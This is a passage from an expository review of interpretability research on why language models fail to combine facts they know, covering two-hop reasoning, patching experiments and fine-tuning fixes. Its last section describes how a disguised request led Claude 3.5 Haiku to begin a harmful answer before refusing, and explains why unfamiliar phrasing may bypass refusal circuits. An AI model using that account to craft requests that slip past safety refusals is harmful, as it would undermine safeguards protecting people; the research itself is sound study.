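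## Two known facts that are not combined

The first step of that procedure, asking for each needed fact separately, is easiest when a question combines exactly two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model needs two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. A researcher can ask who performed the song, then who Lennon's wife was, and then ask the combined question. The combined question is called a two-hop question, and Lennon, the unstated link between the two facts, is called the bridge entity.

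Suppose a model knows the performer for 90% of songs and the spouse for 80% of performers. If the two kinds of knowledge are independent, it has both facts for

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

or 72% of the questions. A score of 40% would then leave 32 percentage points that missing facts do not explain. Independence is only an assumption, since a model that knows one fact about a famous person probably knows others. But however the two are related, the share of questions with both facts must lie between 70% (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) and 80%, so the unexplained part is between 30 and 40 points.

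Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap. They usually measure it by testing the model on each of the separate facts behind a question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models got 19 or 20 of the 20 facts right at each step but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. A typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

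Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted a larger set of questions this way. Llama 3 8B failed 721 two-hop questions, but for 420 of them (58%) it could state both facts when asked separately. For GPT-J, an older and weaker model, the figure was 298 of 860 (35%). As models learn more facts, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore come from failing to combine them.

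A model can answer a question that depends on two facts without combining them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the correct answer, the United States, because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. Unless researchers remove such questions, they will underestimate how often models fail to combine facts they know.

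### Following the bridge entity through the layers

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced the idea that models fail because they find the bridge entity too late. It traced two-hop questions through six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, excluding questions that a model could still answer when part of the prompt was removed, as in "The spouse of *Imagine* is".

The researchers tested which entity a hidden state encoded by copying the state into an unrelated prompt that listed names with short descriptions. The copied state replaced the last name on the list, and the model continued the text. If the model then named John Lennon, they counted him as encoded in that state.

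When the models answered correctly, the bridge entity tended to appear in the early layers, at the last token of the phrase that identifies it (here, "Imagine"). In the middle layers, attention carried information from there to the last token of the prompt. The researchers checked this partly by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and seeing whether the answer changed. The final answer appeared at the prompt's last token, usually in a later layer.

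The table gives the average layer at which each step first became visible in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The failures are questions the model got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

| Step | Correct answers | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity appears at the end of its phrase | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves to the last token | 10.15 | 7.45 |
| Final answer appears at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

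In the failures, the bridge entity appears three layers later than in correct answers, and information seems to leave its position before the entity has appeared there. This apparent early departure may be partly due to the researchers' looser test for failures. For correct answers, blocking attention had to make the answer wrong, but for failures any change in the output counted.

The delay also varied between models. It was about two layers out of 80 in Llama 3 70B but only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appeared slightly *earlier* in the failures. The readout also missed the bridge entity in many cases, including more than half of those in Llama 3 8B. These averages alone are therefore weak evidence that lateness causes the errors.

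### Running out of layers

If the model identifies Lennon late, or that information reaches the last token late, the model may be unable to look up his wife. Each layer has its own weights, and the remaining layers may not contain the fact about her.

*Hopping Too Late* tested this with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer to the same position in an earlier one. Layers that originally ran before a result was computed can then process it.

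Back-patching with the best pair of layers for each question produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the patched position. In all four Llama models, patching the last token corrected more answers than patching the bridge entity's position (47% versus 39% in Llama 3 8B). This suggests that the main difficulty is often using the bridge entity rather than finding it.

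More recently, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supplied the bridge entity from outside. The researchers recorded the model's hidden state as it read the entity's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", and inserted that state into a question that described the entity without naming it. Inserting it in the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% the models reached when the question named the entity. Inserting it in late layers didn't help.

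The researchers also inserted a substitute bridge entity into full two-hop questions, for example Japan in a question about someone from another country, and checked whether the model gave the answer that fits the substitute. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 68% of the questions, Llama 3 8B for 57% and Qwen3 8B for 58%. When the models had to find the original bridge entity themselves, they answered 51%, 43% and 45% correctly. The two sets of scores concern different chains of facts, so they don't show how many failures the insertion would fix. They suggest that a model can often complete the second step if the bridge entity is available early enough and in the right form. The models still failed on many questions with a bridge entity in place, so timing is not the only problem.

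Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that models work through the steps in order. In four-hop questions, the final answer first became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal in two-hop questions, which may be why earlier researchers missed it.

They propose instead that a question's words trigger a broad recall of related entities in the early layers, at several positions at once, and that attention in later layers selects the answer. On this account, a model fails when the combined question triggers the needed fact too weakly or when attention doesn't select it. Back-patching would then help by strengthening the recall.

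An answer readable so early could also be a guess based on the question's wording, and such a guess might have little influence on the output. When Liu and colleagues corrupted early-layer states at the last few tokens, GPT-J's correct answers became much less likely. In Llama 3 8B, this had a far smaller effect than corrupting the states at the question's subject. The early signal may therefore matter mainly in weaker models.

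### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

When facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights, and attention can fetch them in many different layers. Comparing performance with facts in the prompt and facts in the weights shows how much of the difficulty comes from retrieval. Detkov, Karish and colleagues made this comparison in *ImplicitHop* (2026) with 15 open models of 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They switched reasoning off, so the models had to answer immediately.

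The researchers built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They removed chains that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those whose starting entity linked directly to the answer. To test how well the model combined facts from memory, they used only chains for which it had answered each single-fact question correctly. To test how well it combined facts in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name, so that memory couldn't help, and mixed in 16 other chains as distractors.

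| Number of hops | Facts in the prompt | Facts in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | up to 81% | at most 12% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

The ranges are for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. On two-hop questions, these models never failed to combine facts they could read, so they can do this kind of reasoning without writing it out. They had trouble only when they had to recall the facts from their weights, as one would expect if stored facts are available only in certain layers.

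But models can also fail when everything is in the prompt. In another test, Detkov and colleagues listed the links of a random network with 50 to 60 nodes and asked for a node at an exact distance from a starting node. The same three models almost always managed to name a direct neighbour (99–100%), but at a distance of two hops their accuracy fell to between 9% and 40%. If a network has $n$ nodes and any two are linked with probability $p$, a randomly chosen node is exactly two hops from the start with probability

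$$(1-p)\left(1-(1-p^2)^{\,n-2}\right)$$

For 55 nodes with three links each on average, this is about 14%, so the weakest scores are no better than guessing.

This task is harder than following a chain of facts. The starting node has several neighbours, so the model must choose one, find a neighbour of that neighbour, and make sure the result has no direct link to the start. The low scores show that models do poorly at this search, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model can join two particular facts.

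#### Learning to combine facts in a prompt

Models also have to learn to combine two facts in a prompt. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a chain such as "A is the father of B, and B is the father of C". The models could identify A's grandchild when this was the only chain. When the prompt also described an unrelated family, they guessed between the two families' grandchildren.

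Guo and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer on an artificial version of the task. For about the first 400 steps, it learned only to pick the end of a chain at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. By then the first layer attached A to B, the second used A to find B, and the third used B to find C. The larger models also learned to ignore the distracting chains after a little extra training.

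In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that ordinary pretraining teaches this skill slowly. He trained 64 models from scratch and gave them three people's birth years, followed by three statements that a new person was born in the same year as one of the first three. The models had to give the birth year of one of the new people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

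Nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%. If such a model follows the link in a fraction $f$ of the questions and guesses in the rest, then

$$f + \frac{1-f}{3} = 0.5$$

which gives $f = 0.25$. So even these models may have joined the two statements only a quarter of the time. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage. These were base models, which had received no further training after pretraining, and all of them answered almost perfectly when the prompt stated the birth year directly. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, because such skills are hard to add later.

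### Layers that never learned to look facts up

Pretraining may teach models to combine some facts but not others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them.

The model eventually answered every new question that combined two facts from the larger group. It also made progress on questions whose first fact came from the smaller group. But when the second fact came from the smaller group, its accuracy stayed near chance, even after much longer training.

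The researchers attribute this to what the upper layers do when the model learns a single fact. When it learns that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono, for example, the lower layers process Lennon's name and retrieve Ono, and the upper layers only convert that result into an output word. The upper layers are therefore not trained to retrieve Ono from an internal representation of Lennon. A two-hop question about *Imagine* requires them to do this, because the model has not identified Lennon until the end of the lower layers.

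To check this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 with a single linear formula. This worked almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the upper layers do little more than translate the layer 5 state. The prediction was clearly worse for two-hop questions, as expected if those layers have to combine information.

They also tried two repairs. In one, they trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, supplying each fact as hidden states instead of words. This substantially improved performance on the failed questions, although the extra training contained no two-hop examples. In the other, they gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so the model uses the same layers twice. Facts stored in the lower layers are then available again later.

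This looped model answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact came from the neglected group, and 84% when both did. In versions trained on natural-language facts, the scores were 74–79% and 62–66%, respectively. Since the loop supplied no new facts, the ordinary model must have stored what it needed in layers it could no longer use. This controlled result supports the running-out-of-layers account more strongly than back-patching does, because it doesn't depend on choosing the best layers for each question.

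Other work has found similar failures and fixes. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) replaced the bridge entity's name with the hidden state that a model produced after the first fact. The model could not continue from that state on combinations outside the training pattern. Adding training examples that mapped each bridge entity to itself restored two-hop reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a modified attention mechanism that also raised accuracy, by letting lower layers read the results of higher ones.

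Looping may not work as well in realistic training, where a model learns to predict every word and not just the answer. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that an existing looped design answered almost no questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop example. Their own looped models did very well when trained only on answers. When the models were trained on every word, their accuracy rose and then fell, although they could still recall both facts.

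### Pretraining exposure as a rival explanation

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that a model may fail to combine two facts because pretraining never taught it to combine facts about those particular people or things. In that case, the model would lack the skill itself, and there would be no blocked route to repair.

Researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small GPT-2 models on them. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. In the basic version, a model correctly answered 97% of questions about a single attribute but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born.

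The researchers then added two-hop text about some of the people to the pretraining data. They tried nine formats, including ordinary sentences and database-style entries. Some formats named the friend, and others gave only the combined fact. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models further on questions about three quarters of the people in the two-hop text. The table shows how well the models then answered two-hop questions about the remaining quarter and about people who had appeared only in plain biographies.

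| Added two-hop text | People who appeared in two-hop text | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Names the friend, ordinary sentences | 2% | 2% |
| Omits the friend, ordinary sentences | 54% | 1% |
| Omits the friend, database entries | 71% | 1% |
| Both kinds, in both formats | 76% | 1% |

None of the formats helped with people who had appeared only in plain biographies, although with most formats the models still answered the large majority of single-fact questions about those people. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% for everyone. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts. The models may also have learned some of the combined answers as single facts, since the added text could state them directly.

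These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues. In the biographies, each person's friends and enemies were in that person's group, so every question about the untrained group combined two facts, neither of which had appeared in any combination. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model also failed on such questions. They attributed this to its upper layers never having been trained to look those facts up. Exposure during pretraining would provide this training, one fact at a time.

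The two accounts predict different results from repairs. If the model had no way of using the second fact, supplying the bridge entity at an earlier layer should not help. But it did help in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, and reusing the lower layers helped Zhang and colleagues' model on facts it had never combined. So at least some models can look up the second fact, but not at the right stage. Applying such repairs to the biography models would show whether the same is true of them.

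It is also unclear how far results from GPT-2 models with fewer than a billion parameters apply to current systems. Real training data often mentions related facts together, which may provide much of the exposure that the artificial biographies lacked. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models couldn't combine two facts learned in later fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine one such fact with one from pretraining.

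### What written reasoning changes

If a model writes "John Lennon performed *Imagine*" before it answers, the bridge entity, Lennon, becomes part of the text and passes through every layer again. The model can then look up his wife just as it would if asked about her directly, even if it first found his name in a late layer and its upper layers cannot look up facts.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured how much reasoning in writing helps leading models combine facts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly. If errors on separate facts were independent, it would know both facts for about 99.4% of two-hop questions. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of all the multi-hop questions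 correctly, which closed nearly all of the gap between knowing the facts and combining them.

Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor Opus 4, which got 31% of the two-hop questions. GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he started its answer for it and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. He thought it was possible but unlikely that hidden reasoning had inflated its score.

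More recently, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering such questions without a chain of thought, though it still fails some of the hardest ones. The compositionality gap is therefore not a fixed property of transformers, though none of these models has closed it.

Greenblatt also found that adding meaningless text to the prompt helps. With the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score rose from 46% to 60%, and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. The added numbers give the model more positions at which to compute, but they don't let a result from a late layer return to an early one, because the text doesn't depend on what the model has computed. So a shortage of layers alone can't easily explain the improvement. The improvement fits better with the idea that recall is unreliable and that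 more positions give the model more chances to retrieve the right fact.

Putting the relevant facts in the prompt gives some of the same benefit as written reasoning. When Detkov and colleagues supplied the facts under their real names, so that the models could use both the prompt and their memory, accuracy on six-hop questions rose to 36–71%. Accuracy probably stayed well below 100% because the models still had to work out every intermediate answer without writing it down.

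*Hopping Too Late* recommends chain of thought over back-patching for getting better answers, but chain of thought is less precise as a diagnostic test. If a model succeeds only when it reasons in writing, its weights must store the facts, but it could have failed originally because it identified the bridge entity too late, recalled a fact weakly, or had upper layers that never learned to use the second fact. Written reasoning gets around all three problems, so its success doesn't show which one caused the failure.

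## New facts that are memorised but not used in reasoning

Developers often update a language model by fine-tuning it, which is further training on a small set of new examples. The model can soon recite the new facts but often fails questions that combine them. Dai and colleagues, whose patching experiment on biomedical facts is described above, call this the knowing–using gap. They tracked it during training to see what the hidden states contained when a model memorised a fact, and what changed afterwards.

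### Measuring the gap

Dai and colleagues drew facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, six open models correctly answered at most 6% of a sample of questions about single facts, so nearly all the facts were new to them. The researchers then trained the models only on single facts and tested them on questions that combined facts in one of two ways.

In a chaining question, one fact leads to the next. For example, the model learns that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question is which drug targets the genes or proteins that embryos express.

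An intersection question asks what two facts have in common. For example, the model learns that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that it carries the drug propiolactone. It also learns distractors, such as a side effect of acitretin. It must then name the protein that carries both drugs. This is easier, partly because a model that ignored one of the drugs would still answer "ALB".

The accuracy gap is the difference between the two kinds of accuracy at the end of training:

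$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}}(T_{\max}) - A_{\text{gen}}(T_{\max})$$

Here $A_{\text{mem}}$ is accuracy on single facts, $A_{\text{gen}}$ is accuracy on combined questions, and $T_{\max}$ is the last epoch, or pass through the training data. The time lag is

$$\Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}, \qquad T_{\text{gen}} = \min\{t : A_{\text{gen}}(t') = 1 \text{ for all } t' \in [t, t+w]\}$$

where $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the epoch at which the model has memorised the facts. The window $w$ guards against lucky answers. In practice, the model had to answer correctly for 10 epochs in a row.

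To measure the lag, Dai and colleagues trained a fresh copy of a model on the facts behind one question at a time. They mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Qwen 2.5 3B memorised the facts for chaining questions after 10.9 epochs on average and could combine them after 16.9, a lag of 6.0 epochs. But it answered only 32% of the chaining questions correctly at the end of training. When training could change all the weights, the lag fell to 2.1 epochs and accuracy rose to 61%.

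These lags may be underestimates. The average for $T_{\text{gen}}$ includes only questions the model eventually mastered, meaning that its answers stayed correct for 10 epochs. A question it first answered correctly at epoch 25 of a 30-epoch run would therefore be left out.

Training on one question's facts also allows a shortcut. A model that has seen only two training questions, one of them beginning "Which drug targets", might answer "mecasermin" to any question with that beginning. This shortcut is much less useful when the model learns 1,000 facts at once. In that setting, Qwen 2.5 3B answered only 11.4% of chaining questions correctly, though the scoring was also stricter. Its accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% when it learned from 100 to 10,000 facts.

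### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues examined the models' internal states with self-patching, which extends back-patching by also copying states forwards and repeating the test throughout training.

1. Run the combined question and save the hidden state of the entity it names, such as "embryo", at a source layer.
2. Run the same question again, and overwrite the entity's state at a target layer with the saved one.
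3. Let the remaining layers finish, and score the answer.
4. Repeat for every pair of layers and every saved checkpoint from training.

For a model with 28 layers, this gives $28 \times 28 = 784$ scores per question and checkpoint, arranged in a map with source layers as rows and target layers as columns. In the maps that track training, the score is one divided by the rank of the correct answer, so 1 means the model ranks it first.

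On the diagonal, the source and target layers are the same, so the patch replaces a state with itself and the score shows how the model performs without patching. A high score off the diagonal means that a state produces the right answer when moved to a different layer.

Patching rarely helped before a model memorised the facts, but some patches began to work around the time of memorisation. At that point, 73% of the questions that Llama 3.1 8B later answered unaided already had a patch that fully restored the answer, while the unpatched model answered 12% correctly. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 63% and 5%. The region of working patches then grew until it covered the diagonal. When a model never learned to answer a question, the region stopped growing before it covered the diagonal.

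Reaching the diagonal is the same event as answering correctly, so it can't explain why the model succeeds. The growth beforehand is more informative, and Dai and colleagues interpret it as knowledge spreading into more layers. But the growth could also occur because the correct answer is becoming more likely overall. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so cells close to the diagonal should improve at about the same time as the diagonal.

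### How much the best patch recovers

The main results come from models that learned 1,000 facts together. A question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer.

| Model and facts | Single facts | Chaining, unpatched | Chaining, best patch | Intersection, unpatched | Intersection, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% | 95.6% |
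| Qwen 2.5 7B, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% | 98.2% | 99.4% |

For Qwen 2.5 7B on biomedical facts, the accuracy gap is 87 percentage points in chaining and 22 in intersection. Patching removes most of the intersection gap but less than half of the chaining gap.

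Dai and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning stores new facts in early or late layers while reasoning takes place in the middle ones, so storage and reasoning are misaligned. Consistent with this, the most effective patches copied states from early or late layers into middle layers.

The late sources fit the idea that information appears after the layers that need it. The early sources are harder to explain this way, because the middle layers come later and should already receive what they contain. Copying an early state forwards also undoes whatever the layers in between did to it, so the patch may help by removing something that interfered rather than by delivering a stored fact.

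### Why training stalls

Fine-tuning rewards the model only for reciting single facts. If the model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, the loss and its slope with respect to that answer's score $z$ are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The size of the slope falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Once the model has memorised the fact, the loss barely changes the model further, even if the fact is still useless for reasoning. Dai and colleagues argue that this is why the usable region stops growing in the failed runs.

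The optimiser, AdamW, partly compensates for small gradients, so the weights may keep changing for a while. But no term in the loss rewards changes that would help the model combine facts.

### Making the layers agree

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method called layer-wise representation self-distillation. While the model learns each single fact, an extra loss pulls the entity's state in a middle layer towards its state in a later one:

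$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = -\log p + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - \mathrm{sg}(h_i^{\text{late}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the entity's name, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the late state a fixed target in the extra loss, so this loss moves only the middle state. The loss can remain above zero after the model has memorised the fact, so training can keep reducing it. The method needs no combined questions in training and no patches afterwards.

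The table shows chaining accuracy with the stronger of the two settings they tested, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

With self-distillation, accuracy nearly doubled in the Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in the Llama models, while recall of single facts stayed near 98%. The researchers chose the layers in a pilot on Qwen 2.5 3B and used the same relative depths in the other models, which avoids the selection problem of the best patches. But the gains are small. In Qwen 2.5 3B, self-distillation achieved only about a fifth of the improvement from the best patches.

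The pilot also casts doubt on the idea that the method works only by bringing late information to earlier layers. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11, which should help less under that explanation, raised it to 15.9%.

Perhaps it matters more that the model represents the entity in the same form at several depths. After self-distillation, the entity's middle and late states were almost identical, even on chaining questions. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in their looped model, which uses the same layers twice. The bridge entity's state at layer 5 closely matched its ordinary state at layer 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard model.

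### Training on uses of a fact

Another remedy is to train the model on tasks that require the new fact. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *CaKE* (circuit-aware knowledge editing). Knowledge editing replaces individual facts in a model.

Many editing methods change only a few layers. If an edit changes someone's citizenship in the early layers, it may have no effect on a question for which the model identifies the person only in a later layer. An edit in the late layers can fail to change the answer when the model uses the citizenship earlier, for example to find the capital of the person's country.

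For each edited fact, CaKE adds small puzzles with invented details. In one, the model reads what three people are wearing and must give the citizenship of the person in green, so it has to identify the person before using the fact. In another, it reads which countries appear on which pages of a book and must find the page with the person's country, so it has to use the fact first. CaKE then trains the model on these puzzles and plain statements of the fact, using LoRA on all layers.

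After edits with MEMIT, which changes early layers, Qwen 2.5 7B correctly answered 82.6% of the single steps in a benchmark of multi-step questions, but only 11.1% of the full questions. With CaKE, it answered 90.6% of the single steps and 61.4% of the full questions. After ordinary LoRA training, it answered 24.9% of the full questions but only 35.1% of the single steps, so many of its failures may come from missing information.

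The comparison is cleaner for Llama 3 70B, where ordinary LoRA and CaKE produced almost the same accuracy on single steps (93.1% and 93.5%). On full questions, accuracy was 53.2% with LoRA and 65.4% with CaKE, so practice in using the facts gave a benefit beyond learning them. Practice would also help if the model had never learned to combine the facts, so this result doesn't show that they had been in the wrong layers.

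### Testing the misalignment hypothesis

To test whether a patch helps merely by disturbing the model, Dai and colleagues inserted the entity state from an unrelated question. Chaining accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 12.4% to 19.4%, far less than the 50.4% with the model's own states. So disturbing a single layer does not account for most of the gain.

However, the control copied a state only into the layer it came from, which gave 28 attempts per question. Self-patching had 756 attempts that changed anything, 27 times as many. The control corrected 8.0% of the questions the model had failed, and self-patching corrected 43.4%. If accidental successes were independent and equally likely in both tests, self-patching would match its result by luck with

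$$\frac{\ln(1-0.434)}{\ln(1-0.080)} \approx 6.8$$

times as many attempts as the control. Nearby layers give similar results, so the 756 attempts are far from independent, but the control can't rule out that luck explains much of the difference. A stronger control would try unrelated states on all the same pairs of layers.

Other results suggest that the location of the patch matters. In Qwen 2.5 7B runs that had memorised their facts but failed the chaining question, patching the entity's position recovered 64% of answers, compared with 14% at a random position. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the same pairs of layers tended to work when the entity's state came from a single-fact question instead. But both questions name the same entity, so the copied state may supply only the entity's identity, not the new fact.

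Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested the role of layers without patching. They froze some layers of OLMo 7B, an open model, and trained the others on new facts. They then asked the model questions that combined a new fact with one it already knew. The table gives the correct answer's average rank among the options, where 0 is best. Without the training, the average rank was about 9.

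| Frozen layers | Recall of the new fact | New fact needed first | New fact needed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |

The model recalled the facts perfectly in both cases, but how it could use them depended on which layers stored them. Because the researchers controlled which layers could learn, this is stronger evidence for the misalignment hypothesis than a search for the best patch.

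Storing two new facts in the right order across a model's layers may still not be enough for the model to combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into higher layers, but accuracy on questions that required both facts stayed at chance. The paper also argues that if facts were spread evenly across layers and order were the only problem, about half the pairs would already be in the right order. However, this training weakened the model's recall of single facts, so the test does not cleanly rule out layer order as the explanation.

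About half of the biomedical chaining questions still fail after the best patch. As in other two-hop failures, the bridge entity may be in a form that the next lookup can't use, or the model may never have learned to use the other fact as a second step. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) found that models trained on single facts could not use them in a two-hop question unless the facts had appeared in the same role during training. Moving the first entity's state would not fix either problem.

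Self-patching may also target the wrong token. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) transferred fine-tuned weights into the original model at selected tokens and found that models retrieve new facts both at the entity's name and at the last token before the answer, so self-patching at the entity can miss a failure at the last token. It also overwrites whatever the target layer held, which may erase something the model needed.

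Finally, models may store some facts in a form that supports recall but little else. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) taught models arbitrary labels based on facts the models already knew, such as "crab" for places in Europe, without explaining the rule. They tested whether a model that had learned the label for Paris would give the same one to Munich. Across 70 kinds of facts, success correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the original fact before training (0.87 to 0.92 in 11 models). The correlation remained after they accounted for how well the models recalled the facts. However, learning labels from examples is close to what a probe does, so the result may not carry over to questions that chain facts together, which require another lookup.

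## A refusal that came late because parts of a request were not joined

A model also has to combine information when it decides whether to refuse a request. Someone who asks how to make a weapon and someone who asks how to detect one are asking about the same object, so the model has to join the topic with what the person wants to do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a failure to do this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and has since replaced. In response to a disguised request, the model began a harmful answer and refused only after a full sentence.

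### Attribution graphs

Researchers who use probes and patches usually begin with a guess about what information the model holds. Lindsey and colleagues instead mapped how all the features active on a prompt contributed to the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build such a map, called an attribution graph.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's feedforward layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a small fraction of its features on any given text. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feedforward output of that layer and all later ones.

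The researchers then replace the feedforward layers with these features and hold every attention weight at the value it had in the original run. With attention fixed, the input to a feature $t$ is a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum corresponds to one arrow in the graph, and feature $t$ becomes active only if the sum passes a threshold.

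The threshold lets a feature respond to a combination. Suppose a feature for "making a weapon" has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.7 from features for the weapon and 0.6 from features for "make". Neither contribution reaches the threshold alone, but their sum, 1.3, does. But attention first has to bring both to the same token position.

The transcoder misses part of what the feedforward layers do, so the graph includes error nodes that represent the difference. With these nodes, the simplified model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt under study, though it may reach that output by different steps. Because a graph can have millions of arrows, the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate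 them, and group features that play similar roles.

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the features' activations in that model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Combining two chemicals into a danger

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused, although it would write one for either chemical alone. In the graph, features for the chemicals' names activated features for the danger of mixing them. The danger features then activated features for harmful requests, followed by features for refusing and for "I", the word that usually begins the model's refusals. The harmful-request and refusal features are distinct, which fits other evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

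The researchers tested this chain by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activation. When they suppressed the danger features, the model wrote the advertisement. It still added a warning later, because the researchers had not suppressed anything at the positions of the words the model wrote. When they suppressed the harmful-request features but not the danger features, the model wrote something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement.

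The model therefore combined information about the two chemicals into a representation of danger, which it used in its reply. However, setting a feature to a negative value does more than remove it, so these experiments may exaggerate how much the model normally depends on each group of features.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate harms, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature that triggers refusal. The features for particular harms, such as blackmail, respond mostly to the kind of text used in pretraining, while the general harmful-request features respond mostly to conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text also contained very few refusal features. If this explanation is right, a request that looks unlike the fine-tuning examples might activate the knowledge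 of a harm without activating the connection to refusal.

### Writing a word without representing it whole

When a user asked directly how to make a certain weapon, the model refused. Features for the weapon and features for "make" together activated features for making the weapon, which activated the harmful-request features.

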